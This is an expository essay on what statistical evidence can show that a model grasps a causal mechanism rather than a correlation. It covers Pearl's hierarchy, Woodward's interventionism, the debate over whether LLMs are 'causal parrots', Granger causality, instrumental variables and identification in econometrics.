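# Statistical evidence that a model grasps a causal mechanism rather than a correlation

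## What would it mean for a model to grasp a causal mechanism?

A causal mechanism is a relation by which some variables produce another, and it stays the same when somebody sets those variables from outside. An association is a tendency of certain things to occur together in the data. An AI model, a trained system that turns inputs into predictions or answers, may predict an outcome well because it has captured either one, and the predictions can be identical as long as nobody interferes with the variables. Statisticians, economists and philosophers were arguing about how to tell mechanisms from associations well before modern AI. The argument has revived with large language models (LLMs), systems such as GPT-4 that learn to predict the next word across huge collections of text and give fluent answers to causal questions.

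In this field, "model" can also refer to a causal model, which describes which variables produce which others, and how. The question is then whether an AI model has grasped the right causal model, and the answer depends largely on what "grasped" means.

### A hospital with mild and severe patients

A hospital sees 1,000 patients with the same illness, half of them mild cases and half severe. Its doctors give a treatment to severe patients with probability 0.8 and to mild patients with probability 0.2. Mild patients recover with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.8 if not. For severe patients the figures are 0.4 and 0.3. On average, the records look like this:

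| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| Severe | 400 | 160 | 100 | 30 |
| All | 500 | 250 | 500 | 350 |

The treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points among both mild and severe patients, but it looks harmful in the bottom row, where 0.50 of treated patients recover against 0.70 of untreated ones. This reversal happens because four in five treated patients were severe to begin with, and severe patients are less likely to recover whether or not they are treated. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them associated even where neither affects the other. Here it is strong enough to hide the treatment's benefit.

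The share of treated patients who recover, written P(recovery | treated), measures an association. It is the average of the two recovery rates, weighted by the mix of patients who got the treatment: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. The share who would recover if the hospital treated everybody is the result of an intervention. It is the average of the same two rates, weighted by the mix in the whole patient population: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. If the hospital treated nobody, the share would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(recovery | do(treated)) for interventions, where "do" marks a variable that somebody has set rather than just observed.

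The causal model behind the example has three arrows: severity affects treatment, severity affects recovery, and treatment affects recovery. Written as equations, it becomes a structural causal model:

- severity = f₁(U₁)
- treatment = f₂(severity, U₂)
- recovery = f₃(severity, treatment, U₃)

The U terms stand for everything the equations leave out, such as a doctor's habits or a patient's general health. An intervention on treatment replaces the second equation with "treatment = 1" and leaves the other two unchanged. The do-notation refers only to this replacement. 0.65 differs from 0.50 because the original second equation made severe patients more likely to be treated.

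A counterfactual question is about a particular case, given what actually happened. For example, would a severe patient who received the treatment and recovered have recovered without it? The recovery rates for severe patients, 0.4 with treatment and 0.3 without, are not enough to answer this. The treatment might rescue one severe patient in ten and harm none, or rescue three in ten and harm two. Both possibilities produce the same rates, but the chance that she owes her recovery to the treatment is 1/4 in the first and 3/4 in the second. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, make the general point that a randomised trial reveals how outcomes are distributed under each treatment, but not how the two outcomes are related in the same person.

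Pearl arranged these kinds of question in a hierarchy, often under the name "ladder of causation":

| Level | Activity | Question in the hospital | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How often do treated patients recover? | 0.50 |
| Intervention | Doing | How many would recover if the hospital treated everybody? | 0.65 |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Would this recovered patient have recovered untreated? | Not settled by the rates |

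A theorem shows that answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A million more records of treatment and recovery would make the estimates of 0.50 and 0.70 more precise but would never yield 0.65. The full table yields 0.65 only if we also know that severity is the sole confounder, which is itself causal knowledge.

### Relations that survive intervention

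Why should the rates 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 count as describing a mechanism when 0.50 and 0.70 do not? The philosopher James Woodward has given the most influential answer. For Woodward, a relation between X and Y is causal only if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on X. In *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002), Woodward uses the stock example of a falling barometer, which goes with a coming storm because low atmospheric pressure produces both. If someone sets the needle at random, the correlation with storms disappears.

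The words "at least some" matter because a rule can describe a mechanism even if it holds only over a limited range. Woodward's example is a block sliding down a slope, where friction is proportional to the force pressing the surfaces together. The rule still predicts the friction if that force increases somewhat, but it fails if the force becomes enormous or the slope is greased. A test of causal understanding therefore has to specify the range over which a relation should hold, since almost no relation outside fundamental physics holds everywhere.

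Suppose the hospital administrator starts assigning treatment by coin flip. Treated patients with severe cases still recover at a rate of 0.4, and those with mild cases at 0.9. The overall rate among treated patients rises from 0.50 to 0.65 because the doctors had favored severe cases for treatment. Woodward also requires modularity, meaning that it must be possible in principle to change one part of a mechanism without changing the others. The doctors' rule and the patients' response to treatment are separate parts in this sense. If changing one part always altered another, Woodward would conclude that the system had been divided into the wrong parts.

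A deliberate act can fail to be an intervention. A doctor who chooses freely whom to treat may still choose by severity, which leaves the confounding in place. Or the treatment may do nothing while the attention that comes with it helps, as in a placebo effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists conditions that exclude such cases. The intervention must completely replace whatever used to determine X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, or share a cause with Y that works by such a route. It must also leave the other causes of Y as they were. Assigning treatment by coin flip, with a dummy pill for the untreated, comes close to meeting all these conditions.

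Critics have long complained that this account is circular, since each of those conditions uses causal language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the account cannot reduce causation to something else, but says it is still informative. An experimenter can check that a coin flip is independent of severity without already knowing whether the treatment works, and so can use some causal knowledge to learn something different about causes. Similarly, researchers testing an AI model must already know, or stipulate, what would happen under the intervention in order to mark its answers.

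On one rival account, a cause must pass energy or some other conserved quantity to its effect. Woodward's counterexample is lactose digestion in *E. coli*. When lactose is present, the bacterium makes enzymes to digest it, because a molecule formed from the lactose disables a repressor that otherwise blocks the genes for those enzymes. The molecule does not obviously transfer energy to the enzymes, but adding or removing lactose controls whether the bacterium makes them. This counts as causation on the interventionist account, which applies equally well to prices, policies and hospital rules, where energy transfer is irrelevant.

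### Three readings of "grasps"

Suppose somebody describes the hospital to an AI model, and it answers that treating everyone would bring the recovery rate to 0.65. We might draw at least three claims from this answer.

The weakest criterion is behavioural, and it requires only that the AI model answer as if it had the causal model. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) state a version of it in *Causal Parrots*, where a machine learning model is "causal" with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional fact, wherever that fact came from. This standard is useful for anyone who just needs correct answers, but it is easy to meet on a short list of questions. For example, a file containing the numbers 0.65 and 0.55 would meet it for the two questions about treating everybody and nobody.

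A stronger claim is that an outsider could recover the causal model from the answers. Suppose an examiner asks what would happen under universal treatment if 70% of patients were severe instead of half, with each group responding as before. The correct answer is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. If the examiner knows both patient mixes, this answer and the earlier 0.65 give two equations in two unknowns, whose solution is 0.9 for mild patients and 0.4 for severe ones. The same two numbers also account for an answer of 0.80 to a third question, with 20% severe. When an AI model's answers are consistent in this way, the examiner can recover a causal model from them, whether or not anything inside the AI model looks like one. If the answers conflict, no single causal model fits them all.

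Zečević and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind. They asked LLMs about a causal link between every ordered pair of variables in a data set, using five different wordings, and assembled the answers into a graph. Five variables required 100 questions. With GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, changing the wording altered the graph considerably. So even where one wording produced a good graph, it would be a stretch to treat that graph as GPT-3's consistent answer.

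The strongest claim is that the AI model's own computation uses a causal model to arrive at the answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, defend judging understanding by internal computation. They start from the common philosophical view that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect, and contrast this with "Blockhead", Ned Block's imaginary machine that produces intelligent conversation from a gigantic table of stored replies. A big enough table could pass any finite behavioural test, and an outsider could also recover a causal model from its replies, but it has no compact set of connections from which the replies follow. Beckmann and Queloz also hold that a single LLM can contain memorised fragments, shallow rules of thumb and more principled circuits. If they are right, an AI model might grasp a mechanism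 in one task and merely match patterns in the next.

Recalling a causal fact is also different from working one out. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines "level-1" causal reasoning as retrieving causal knowledge from the model's parameters or from the text in front of it, and "level-2" as deducing causal knowledge that may be new. A model trained on encyclopaedias can recall whether altitude affects temperature, but it has to calculate the hospital's 0.65 from the numbers given, at least until that example appears in its training data. The same paper notes that working things out is not always better. A physician who remembers that smoking causes lung cancer has no need to derive it again, and could get it wrong by trying. But recall doesn't help with a mechanism that nobody has written about yet.

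### The dispute of 2023

The modern argument over LLMs took shape in 2023 around two papers. One, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* by Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan, reported that LLMs did better than established causal algorithms on several tasks, including deciding which of two variables causes the other. *Deep Causal Learning*, a 2022 survey that its authors later updated, also reports that the LLMs in that study were 92% accurate on counterfactual questions, 20 points above earlier methods.

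These surprising results stem from a difference in inputs. A conventional algorithm for discovering causes receives columns of numbers and looks for statistical signs of which variable causes which, while an LLM receives the names of the variables. Ma (2024), in *Causal Inference with Large Language Model*, counts this as an advantage, because names and context let an LLM draw on domain knowledge and common sense, much as a human expert would. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it also means the two methods were solving different problems. A win for the LLM is therefore evidence of its knowledge of altitude and temperature, and much weaker evidence that it could infer a cause from measurements.

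Zečević and colleagues took the other side, claiming that LLMs "talk causality" but are not causal. Observational data cannot settle causal questions without causal assumptions, and LLMs learn only from existing text. They propose that LLMs can still get such questions right because the text contains the assumptions. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.791, and national wealth is a plausible confounder. An algorithm given only the chocolate and Nobel figures could not work that out. But if people have written that chocolate does not produce Nobel prizes, an LLM can learn to associate the question with the correct reply. This association between sentences then supplies a fact about interventions in the world. Zečević and colleagues call such associations "correlations of causal facts", and they conjecture that whenever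 an LLM answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it suited the training objective. If so, LLMs repeat causal facts without understanding them, as a parrot would.

Their experiments gave the conjecture only partial support. They asked LLMs about chains such as "A causes B, B causes C", and GPT-3 coped with up to five variables before it began to fail. On a variant with invented words like "quab" and "blaong", GPT-3 got none of six questions right and GPT-4 got all six. Because the words were invented, GPT-4 cannot have been reciting stored facts about them. Still, following a chain takes much simpler reasoning than computing 0.65. Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the conjecture, which would require tracing the relevant facts in the training data and showing that reciting them was the best strategy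 in training. They regard both as close to infeasible. Scores alone can hardly count against the parrot hypothesis, because it can explain correct answers as recitation and wrong answers as failed recall.

The two groups disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. According to Zečević and colleagues, Kıcıman's group had read an earlier version of the parrot argument and accepted it as a reasonable explanation of their own results. Both sides could agree that LLMs often give correct answers about known causes. On the behavioural reading, that is already a success, and the parrot objection matters only to someone who wants one of the stronger readings or needs answers about unfamiliar systems. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) took roughly this middle position the same spring in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*. They argued that LLMs could answer from existing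 causal knowledge, like a panel of experts, but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily.

The LLMs in these experiments are now several generations old, so their error rates reveal little about current ones. The suspicion that LLMs answer from memory has held up better. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs had memorised several of the causal graphs most often used to test them, and did much worse on a graph published after their training. Amit Sharma, one of Kıcıman's co-authors in 2023, also co-wrote this paper. It argues that recall is still useful, because most scientific studies mix familiar variables with new ones, and an LLM that correctly fills in the familiar part of a causal graph saves a scientist work even if it is only remembering.

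## Why is accurate prediction not enough?

Developers track an LLM's training by how well it predicts text. If successful prediction revealed causes, predicting well enough would show that a model grasps mechanisms. Many economists have used prediction to look for causes since 1969. They can seldom experiment on a whole economy, but they have decades of records on prices, output and money, so they check whether one series helps to forecast another.

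### Granger's definition and two tests

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, started from the assumption that the future cannot cause the past. Suppose somebody makes the best possible forecast of y from all the information in the universe up to the previous period, and then makes it again without the history of x. On Granger's definition, x causes y if leaving out x makes the forecast worse:

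σ²(y | U) < σ²(y | U − x)

U is all the past information, and σ² is the variance of the forecast error. If y also causes x in this sense, there is feedback between them.

Nobody can forecast from everything in the universe, and Granger called this part of the definition "completely unreal". The testable version uses a chosen set of series and considers only linear forecasts. With two series and p past periods, the regression is

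y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + … + aₚy(t−p) + b₁x(t−1) + … + bₚx(t−p) + e(t)

The investigator fits this equation with and without the x terms. If the x terms reduce the errors by more than chance would explain, at least one of the b coefficients differs from zero, and x "Granger-causes" y.

The economist Christopher Sims introduced a second version of the test in 1972. It regresses x on past, present and future values of y. If x does not help to forecast y, the coefficients on the future values of y should be zero, because those values then add no information about x. The two tests differ in statistical detail but check the same hypothesis.

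*Atheoretical Macroeconometrics* (Cooley and LeRoy, 1985) illustrates both tests with a central bank that sets the money supply by spinning a roulette wheel. Past income cannot help forecast the wheel, so income does not Granger-cause money. Future money also doesn't help explain today's income once past and present money are included. The tests give the right answer here, but it is easy to construct cases where they don't.

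### A predictor with no effect

Suppose a variable z affects x after one period and y after two:

- x(t) = z(t−1) + u(t)
- y(t) = z(t−2) + v(t)

As in Woodward's example, z could be atmospheric pressure, x a barometer reading and y the strength of a storm. Let z, u and v be independent random noise, each with variance 1.

Past values of y do not help forecast y, because every period brings new noise, so the forecast error has variance 2. But x(t−1) contains z(t−2), which also enters y(t). Using the best forecast from x(t−1), which is 0.5x(t−1), reduces the error variance to 1.5. With enough data, a Granger test will almost certainly detect this improvement. Past values of y do not help forecast x, so the test will indicate one-way causation from x to y. Yet x does not appear in the equation for y. If somebody sets x to 10, the fitted regression forecasts a y of 5 in the next period, while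 the true average of y stays at 0.

Adding z to the regression solves the problem, because z(t−2) alone reduces the error variance to 1 and x then contributes nothing. Granger described this kind of "spurious causality" in the original paper and recommended widening the set of series. This requires an investigator to suspect that z matters and to have measurements of it. Hoover (2006), in *Causality in Economics and Econometrics*, works through a system in which x and y are the only relevant variables. In that system, x affects y whenever it Granger-causes y, but this is no longer guaranteed if the regression omits a relevant variable.

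Granger also warned that infrequent data can mislead. If x affects y one month later but the data are recorded every two months, the effect can look instantaneous. Infrequent data can also make one-way causation look like feedback. He also warned that his definition does not work for series that are perfectly predictable from their own past. If x and y both grow by a fixed amount each period, either one forecasts the other exactly, and Granger saw no way to tell from the series whether one caused the other.

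### A cause with no predictive value

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose that

y(t+1) = 0.8y(t) + x(t) + e(t+1)

where e is unpredictable noise. Raising x by one raises y by one in the next period. Now suppose that a controller who wants to keep y near zero always sets x(t) = −0.8y(t). The first two terms cancel, leaving y(t+1) = e(t+1). The history of x is no help in forecasting y, so x does not Granger-cause y.

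The controller's x nevertheless greatly reduces the variance of y. If x stayed at zero, the variance would be 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8 times what it is under control. This effect can't be estimated from the records because x is always an exact multiple of y. A regression of y(t+1) on y(t) and x(t) fits equally well with coefficients of 0.8 and 1, with 0 and 0, or with −0.8 and −1, so the data are compatible with x raising y, having no effect on it, or lowering it.

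In Hoover's example, a helmsman steers a ship through heavy seas. If the helmsman moves the rudder to cancel every wave, the ship goes straight, and the rudder's position does not predict its course. Someone who saw only the records of the rudder and the course might conclude that the rudder had no effect. The same can happen in economic policy, since a policymaker who successfully stabilises something removes the correlation that would have shown the policy working. Cooley and LeRoy note that in some standard models of optimal control, theory predicts that the control variable will not Granger-cause its target.

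A controller that makes random errors provides more information about the true coefficient than a perfect one. If x(t) = −0.8y(t) + w(t), where w is the controller's independent random error, the regression can recover the true coefficient of 1. But if w has a hundredth of the variance of e, the estimate takes about 400 periods to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance.

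### Money and income

The best-known use of these tests was in a dispute over whether money drives income. The two rise and fall together, and money often moves first. According to Econlib's biography of Sims, Milton Friedman argued that changes in the money supply caused changes in income. James Tobin and other Keynesians replied that people hold more money when they expect their income to rise, so income could be driving money even if money moved first.

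Sims applied the new tests to this question in 1972. According to the survey *Causality and probability*, he used only two series, money and gross national product (GNP), with eight past and four future values. He found that money Granger-caused GNP but not the reverse. Cooley and LeRoy quote him as concluding that the data "verify the null hypothesis" that regressions of GNP on money have a causal interpretation. In the same article, as quoted in Mises Wire's *Granger Causality*, he described the logic as "a sophisticated version of the post hoc ergo propter hoc principle", the inference from "after this" to "because of this".

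Eight years later, *Comparison of Interwar and Postwar Business Cycles* (Sims, 1980) fitted a vector autoregression, a system of equations in which each series depends on past values of all of them. When the system contained monthly data on production, prices and money, money was still firmly prior in Granger's sense, both between the wars and after 1945, and it accounted for a substantial share of the variation in production. But when Sims added a short-term interest rate, the central role of money "evaporates" for the postwar period. *Causality and probability* puts money's remaining share at 4% of the variance in output.

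The forecasting results alone don't show whether the interest rate reflects a confounder or is a link in the causal chain from money to production. As in the barometer example, the interest rate may reveal something that had been moving both money and production. Sims leaned towards an explanation of this sort, in which expectations drive investment and money plays a passive role. But money could also affect production through interest rates. The interest rate would then already contain the information that money provides about later production, so money would lose its predictive value while still being a cause.

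Economists disagreed even about the forecasting results, and *Interpreting Evidence on Money-Income Causality* notes that they had reached "puzzlingly different conclusions" from closely related tests. It reports that M1, a narrow measure of money, does help to predict industrial production, even with prices and an interest rate in the regression, once the analysis treats long-run trends properly. The answer depended on the investigator's choice of variables, number of past values and treatment of trends, and anyone who already knew the right choices would know a good deal about the mechanism.

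### The exogeneity that policy analysis needs

Cooley and LeRoy's main objection would stand even if everybody agreed on the variables. Economists call a variable exogenous if its value comes from outside the system under study. Sims had treated his 1972 result as evidence that money was exogenous, which would justify reading a regression of income on money causally. Cooley and LeRoy argue that this runs together two kinds of exogeneity. A stripped-down version of their model has two equations:

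- money(t) = θ·income(t) + β·income(t−1) + ε₁(t)
- income(t) = γ·money(t) + 0.8·income(t−1) + ε₂(t)

The shocks ε₁ and ε₂ are independent of each other and over time. A policymaker wants to know γ, the effect of money on income in the same quarter. Regressing income on money and last quarter's income gives γ if money does not respond to income within the quarter (θ = 0). Cooley and LeRoy call money "predetermined" in that case. Money is "strictly exogenous" if last quarter's income does not affect it either (θ = β = 0).

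The Granger test checks neither condition directly. It asks whether last quarter's income helps to forecast money. Solving the two equations for money gives the relevant coefficient:

(β + 0.8θ) / (1 − θγ)

This is zero if money is strictly exogenous, but also if β = −0.8θ. Suppose θ = 0.5 and β = −0.4. The central bank then reacts to the part of this quarter's income that it could not predict from last quarter's, which is plausible. Past income doesn't help to forecast money, so the test doesn't detect the central bank's reaction. Suppose also that money has no effect on income, so γ = 0. If the two shocks have equal variance, the regression of income on money still produces a coefficient of 0.4, because income affects money.

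The error can go the other way too. If the central bank reacts only to last quarter's income, that income does help to forecast money, and the test rejects exogeneity. But the regression still estimates γ correctly. All four combinations are possible:

| Central bank's rule | Does past income help to forecast money? | Does the regression give money's true effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores income | No | Yes |
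| Reacts to last quarter's income | Yes | Yes |
| Reacts to the unexpected part of this quarter's income | No | No |
| Reacts to all of this quarter's income | Yes | No |

Cooley and LeRoy conclude that the tests are irrelevant to whether a correlation can be interpreted causally. A strictly exogenous variable must pass the tests, so failing them is evidence against strict exogeneity, but passing them does not establish it. Strict exogeneity has a narrower use in policy analysis, where it ensures that raising the money supply and letting later reactions follow has the same effect as fixing the money supply's whole future path.

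Sims had tried to answer part of this objection in 1977. He listed the known ways in which a variable could pass the test without being exogenous, such as measurement error and optimal control, and argued that none applied naturally to money and GNP. Cooley and LeRoy reply that this argument works only for someone already confident that no such mechanism was at work. The data fit equally well whether the variable is exogenous or passes the test for one of these other reasons, so the confidence has to come from something other than the data. I find the logic of that reply hard to fault, but an economist could still have good independent reasons for the confidence.

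Cooley and LeRoy accept several uses of the same methods where the question is about prediction. Vector autoregressions are good for forecasting and for summarising how series move together, and they can reveal patterns for theorists to explain. They can also test theories that have implications for predictability. For example, some theories of efficient financial markets imply that no public information helps to forecast returns, so a series that Granger-causes returns is evidence against them.

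### When the test does have a causal reading

Halbert White and Xun Lu later worked out when a Granger test reveals a real effect. *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (White and Pettenuzzo, 2010) restates their results for a system in which past values of x may directly affect y. The main condition, conditional exogeneity, is that past x is independent of the unobserved influences on y, given the past of y and a set of additional measured variables. The second is that the past of y and those additional variables do not completely determine x. When both hold, x Granger-causes y if and only if it has a direct effect on y.

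These conditions explain the failures in both worked examples. In the barometer example, the unobserved variable z influences y and is correlated with x, so conditional exogeneity fails until we measure z and include it. The perfect controller violates the second condition because past y completely determines x. The condition holds again if the controller makes random errors.

A companion result is that, if x has no direct effect on y, Granger causality appears exactly when conditional exogeneity fails. A positive test therefore means that x affects y directly or that the exogeneity assumption is wrong. In *Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems*, Chalak, Lu and White use the same idea of direct causation to connect Granger's and Pearl's approaches, which many had considered unrelated.

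This is a real defence of the test, but its causal conclusion depends on an assumption about unobserved influences. White and Pettenuzzo say that choosing suitable additional variables takes knowledge of the system. They also point out that the coefficients on those variables have no causal meaning, even though including the variables improves the forecast. So a fitted equation can contain some coefficients that describe a mechanism and others that only help to predict, and its accuracy does not show which are which.

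### Prediction loss in an AI model

An LLM's prediction loss is its average penalty for giving a low probability to the word that comes next. A Granger test compares another kind of loss, squared forecast error, with and without x. Retraining an AI model without one of its inputs to see how much its loss rises is much the same test without the restriction to linear forecasts, and it fails in the same ways. An AI model trained on the barometer records would minimise its loss by using x to predict y, while one trained on the perfect controller's records could reach the lowest possible loss without using x.

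A larger AI model would still have this problem, because different causal models can generate identical data. Suppose x is normally distributed with variance 1, and y equals x plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The same joint distribution arises if y comes first, with variance 2, and x equals 0.5y plus independent normal noise with variance 0.5. Intervening to raise x by one raises y by one in the first model but doesn't change y in the second. Every predictor has the same expected loss under both models, so a low loss can't show which one is correct. Similarly, a neural network may predict planetary orbits accurately without having learned the law of gravity.

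Unlike a record of money and income under one policy, an LLM's training text also contains reports of interventions. Suppose the hospital reports its coin-flip trial in the sentence "65% of treated patients recovered". To predict that number, an LLM needs the result of the intervention, not the 50% from the ordinary records. Learning to predict such text could therefore teach an LLM something about mechanisms.

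A low average loss is weak evidence that a language model has grasped a causal mechanism. Suppose one word in 100,000 reports the result of an intervention, and the model gives each of those words about 1/150 of the probability it should. This adds about 5 to the loss on each such word, measured in natural logarithms, but only 0.00005 to the average. An evaluator would have to score those words separately to notice the failure. Even a good score on them would not rule out the possibility that the model is only repeating patterns from its training text.

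## What lets data reveal a mechanism?

Econometricians call a causal quantity identified if it has the same value in every causal model that satisfies the stated assumptions and could have generated the data. For example, the effect of x on y is not identified if a model in which x affects y and a model in which y affects x fit the data equally well.

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split the inference from data to mechanism into two steps. The first is to infer the probability distribution behind a finite sample, which more data makes easier. The second is to infer, from that distribution, the equations that describe how people behave. To study the second step alone, Koopmans imagined an investigator with unlimited observations. If two sets of equations imply the same distribution, even this investigator cannot choose between them.

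### Supply and demand

The standard example is a market. Suppose that buyers of a fruit demand q = 100 − 2p + d and growers supply q = 10 + p + w, where p is the price and q the quantity. The term d raises demand, perhaps because a rival fruit is scarce, and w raises supply, perhaps because of good rain. Each is either 0 or 15, and the four combinations are equally common. The price settles where the two quantities match:

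| d | w | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| 15 | 0 | 35 | 45 |
| 0 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| 15 | 15 | 30 | 55 |

Regressing quantity on price over these four equilibria gives a slope of −0.5, which is neither the demand slope of −2 nor the supply slope of 1. When d rises, the market moves up along the supply curve. When w rises, it moves down along the demand curve. The regression averages the two slopes, weighting each by the variance of the term that traces it out:

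slope = [1 × Var(d) + (−2) × Var(w)] / [Var(d) + Var(w)]

If w had nine times the variance of d, the slope would be −1.7, close to that of the demand curve. If the variances were reversed, it would be 0.7, closer to that of the supply curve. Working (1927), in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, concluded that whether the fitted curves of the time approximated demand or supply depended on which of the two varied more.

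In 1914 the economist Henry Moore announced a new type of demand curve for pig iron, on which the price rises with the quantity sold. Philip Wright replied a year later that Moore's curve was probably the supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) recounts Wright's example of manufacturers who quadruple their output in the hope of higher prices and then lose faith in Moore's predictions.

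It helps surprisingly little to know that demand slopes down and supply slopes up. Koopmans imagined a prankster who mixes the two true equations and presents the results as the real ones. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives a fake demand curve, and one sixth plus five sixths gives a fake supply curve:

- q = 70 − p + (2d + w)/3
- q = 25 + 0.5p + (d + 5w)/6

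Both equations hold at all four equilibria and slope in the right directions, so an investigator who sees only prices and quantities has no grounds for rejecting them. Suppose the government then taxes growers 9 per unit. The average quantity sold falls by 6 under the true equations and by 3 under the fake ones, and the investigator couldn't tell which forecast is right from any number of untaxed market days. The investigator could reject the fake equations by assuming that the shifts in supply and demand are independent, because the fake shifts are correlated. But prices and quantities alone can't support that assumption about the market.

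### Instruments

Suppose the investigator also records the rain, w, and knows that it affects growers but not buyers. That rules out the prankster's demand curve, which contains w. Comparing dry days with wet ones gives the true demand slope. Rain lowers the average price from 32.5 to 27.5 and raises the average quantity from 42.5 to 52.5, so the slope is 10/(−5) = −2.

Econometricians call w an instrument. The general slope estimate is Cov(q, w)/Cov(p, w), the instrument's covariance with the quantity divided by its covariance with the price. Rain does not identify the supply curve, because the true supply equation contains w and the prankster can still mix some of the demand equation into it. But if rain is independent of d, the investigator can now calculate d = q − 100 + 2p for each day and use it as a second instrument. Raising d from 0 to 15 raises the average price and the average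 quantity by 5 each, so the supply slope is 1.

Philip Wright published this method in 1928, in an appendix to a book on tariffs on animal and vegetable oils, and applied it to butter and flaxseed. Stock and Trebbi (2003) infer in *Who Invented Instrumental Variable Regression?* that he used yield per acre to shift supply and the price of a substitute to shift demand. Economists largely overlooked the appendix, and the single-equation version of the method was not rediscovered until after the Second World War.

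An instrument for the demand curve must meet three conditions:

- It changes the price.
- It affects the quantity demanded only through the price.
- It is unrelated to everything else that shifts demand.

The first condition is easy to check, since the average price differs between wet and dry days. The other two concern influences on buyers that the investigator does not observe. Imagine a second market, where many buyers are farmers who spend more after good rain. Supply is as before, but demand is

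q = 70 − p + w/3 + e

where e is 0 or 10, independently of the rain. This market produces the same four combinations of price and quantity, with the same rain. The instrument therefore gives −2 again, but the true slope is −1. Nothing in the records of price, quantity and rain distinguishes the two markets, so the investigator has to know something about the buyers. Wright had seen this problem in Moore's data: rainfall shifts the supply of crops, but it can shift the demand for pig iron by changing business conditions.

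A second instrument for the same curve offers a partial check. If the two instruments give different slopes in a large sample, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but both instruments may be invalid in the same way even if they agree. *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* argues that a model can pass every such check, even with unlimited data, without being the only valid representation. It proposes using structural breaks, times when the system changes, to distinguish between the remaining models.

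The coin flip in the hospital trial is also an instrument, and an unusually good one. The administrator knows from how a coin works that the flip is unrelated to severity. The case for rain as an instrument is weaker because nobody assigned it to the markets at random.

### Structural parameters and reduced forms

The Cowles Commission, a research group founded to bring mathematics and economics together, turned these arguments into a general theory in the 1940s. Trygve Haavelmo, who supplied much of the groundwork, distinguished the free changes a theory considers, such as a change in price with all else fixed, from the changes in economic records, where every variable obeys the whole system of equations at once. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of representing an intervention by altering an equation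 to Haavelmo's 1943 work. Pearl's do-notation developed from this idea.

The Cowles economists called the −2 in the demand equation a structural parameter. It describes a mechanism, the response of buyers to price, and stays put when policy or some other mechanism changes. Solving the two equations for price and quantity gives the reduced form:

- p = 30 + d/3 − w/3
- q = 40 + d/3 + 2w/3

Each coefficient here depends on how both buyers and growers respond to price. If growers became more responsive and the supply slope rose from 1 to 3, the effect of a unit of w on price would shrink from −1/3 to −1/5, and its effect on quantity from 2/3 to 2/5. The ratio of the quantity effect to the price effect would still be −2, because the buyers' response to price has not changed.

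Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, points out that reduced forms can be causal too. The coefficient of −1/3 correctly gives the effect of rain on the price as long as both curves keep their slopes. That is enough to forecast prices after a wet season, but designing the tax on growers requires knowing how each side of the market responds to price, which is why Wright put his method in a book about tariffs.

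In practice the assumptions were hard to defend. Heckman writes that by the mid-1960s economists widely regarded the Cowles programme as an intellectual success but an empirical failure. Sims called its identifying assumptions "incredible" and developed vector autoregressions partly to do without them. These models described the data better, but critics found them hard to interpret and of limited use for judging policy. The later "natural experiment" movement looked for instruments that were closer to random. Heckman objects that its studies often stand alone and do not predict the effects of new policies. I think the older economists were right about what policy analysis requires, even if they often could not meet those requirements.

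### The causal hierarchy theorem

The prankster's trick works in one market with linear curves. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a much more general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, for structural causal models that have no causal loops and finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values.

The interventional level of any such model, M, "collapses" to its observational level if every causal model with the same observational distribution as M agrees with M on all interventional questions. Its counterfactual level collapses to its interventional level if every causal model that matches M in all possible experiments also agrees with M on all counterfactual questions. The theorem is that, for almost all M, neither collapse occurs. For these models, someone who knew the observational distribution exactly still could not answer every interventional question, and someone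 who knew the result of every possible experiment still could not answer every counterfactual one.

In one of their examples, half of patients take a treatment, and half recover in both the treated and untreated groups. The treatment may have no effect at all, or a quarter of all patients might need it to recover but ordinarily never take it, while it makes no difference to anybody else. With the right mix of outcomes among the others, the records would be identical in both cases. But in the second case, treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4, because the treatment would reach the patients who need it.

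"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of causal models, just as a line has zero area in a square. The space has finitely many dimensions, and each model's position in it is given by the probabilities the model assigns to counterfactual events, so two models that agree on all these probabilities count as one point. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space has zero probability of being an exception.

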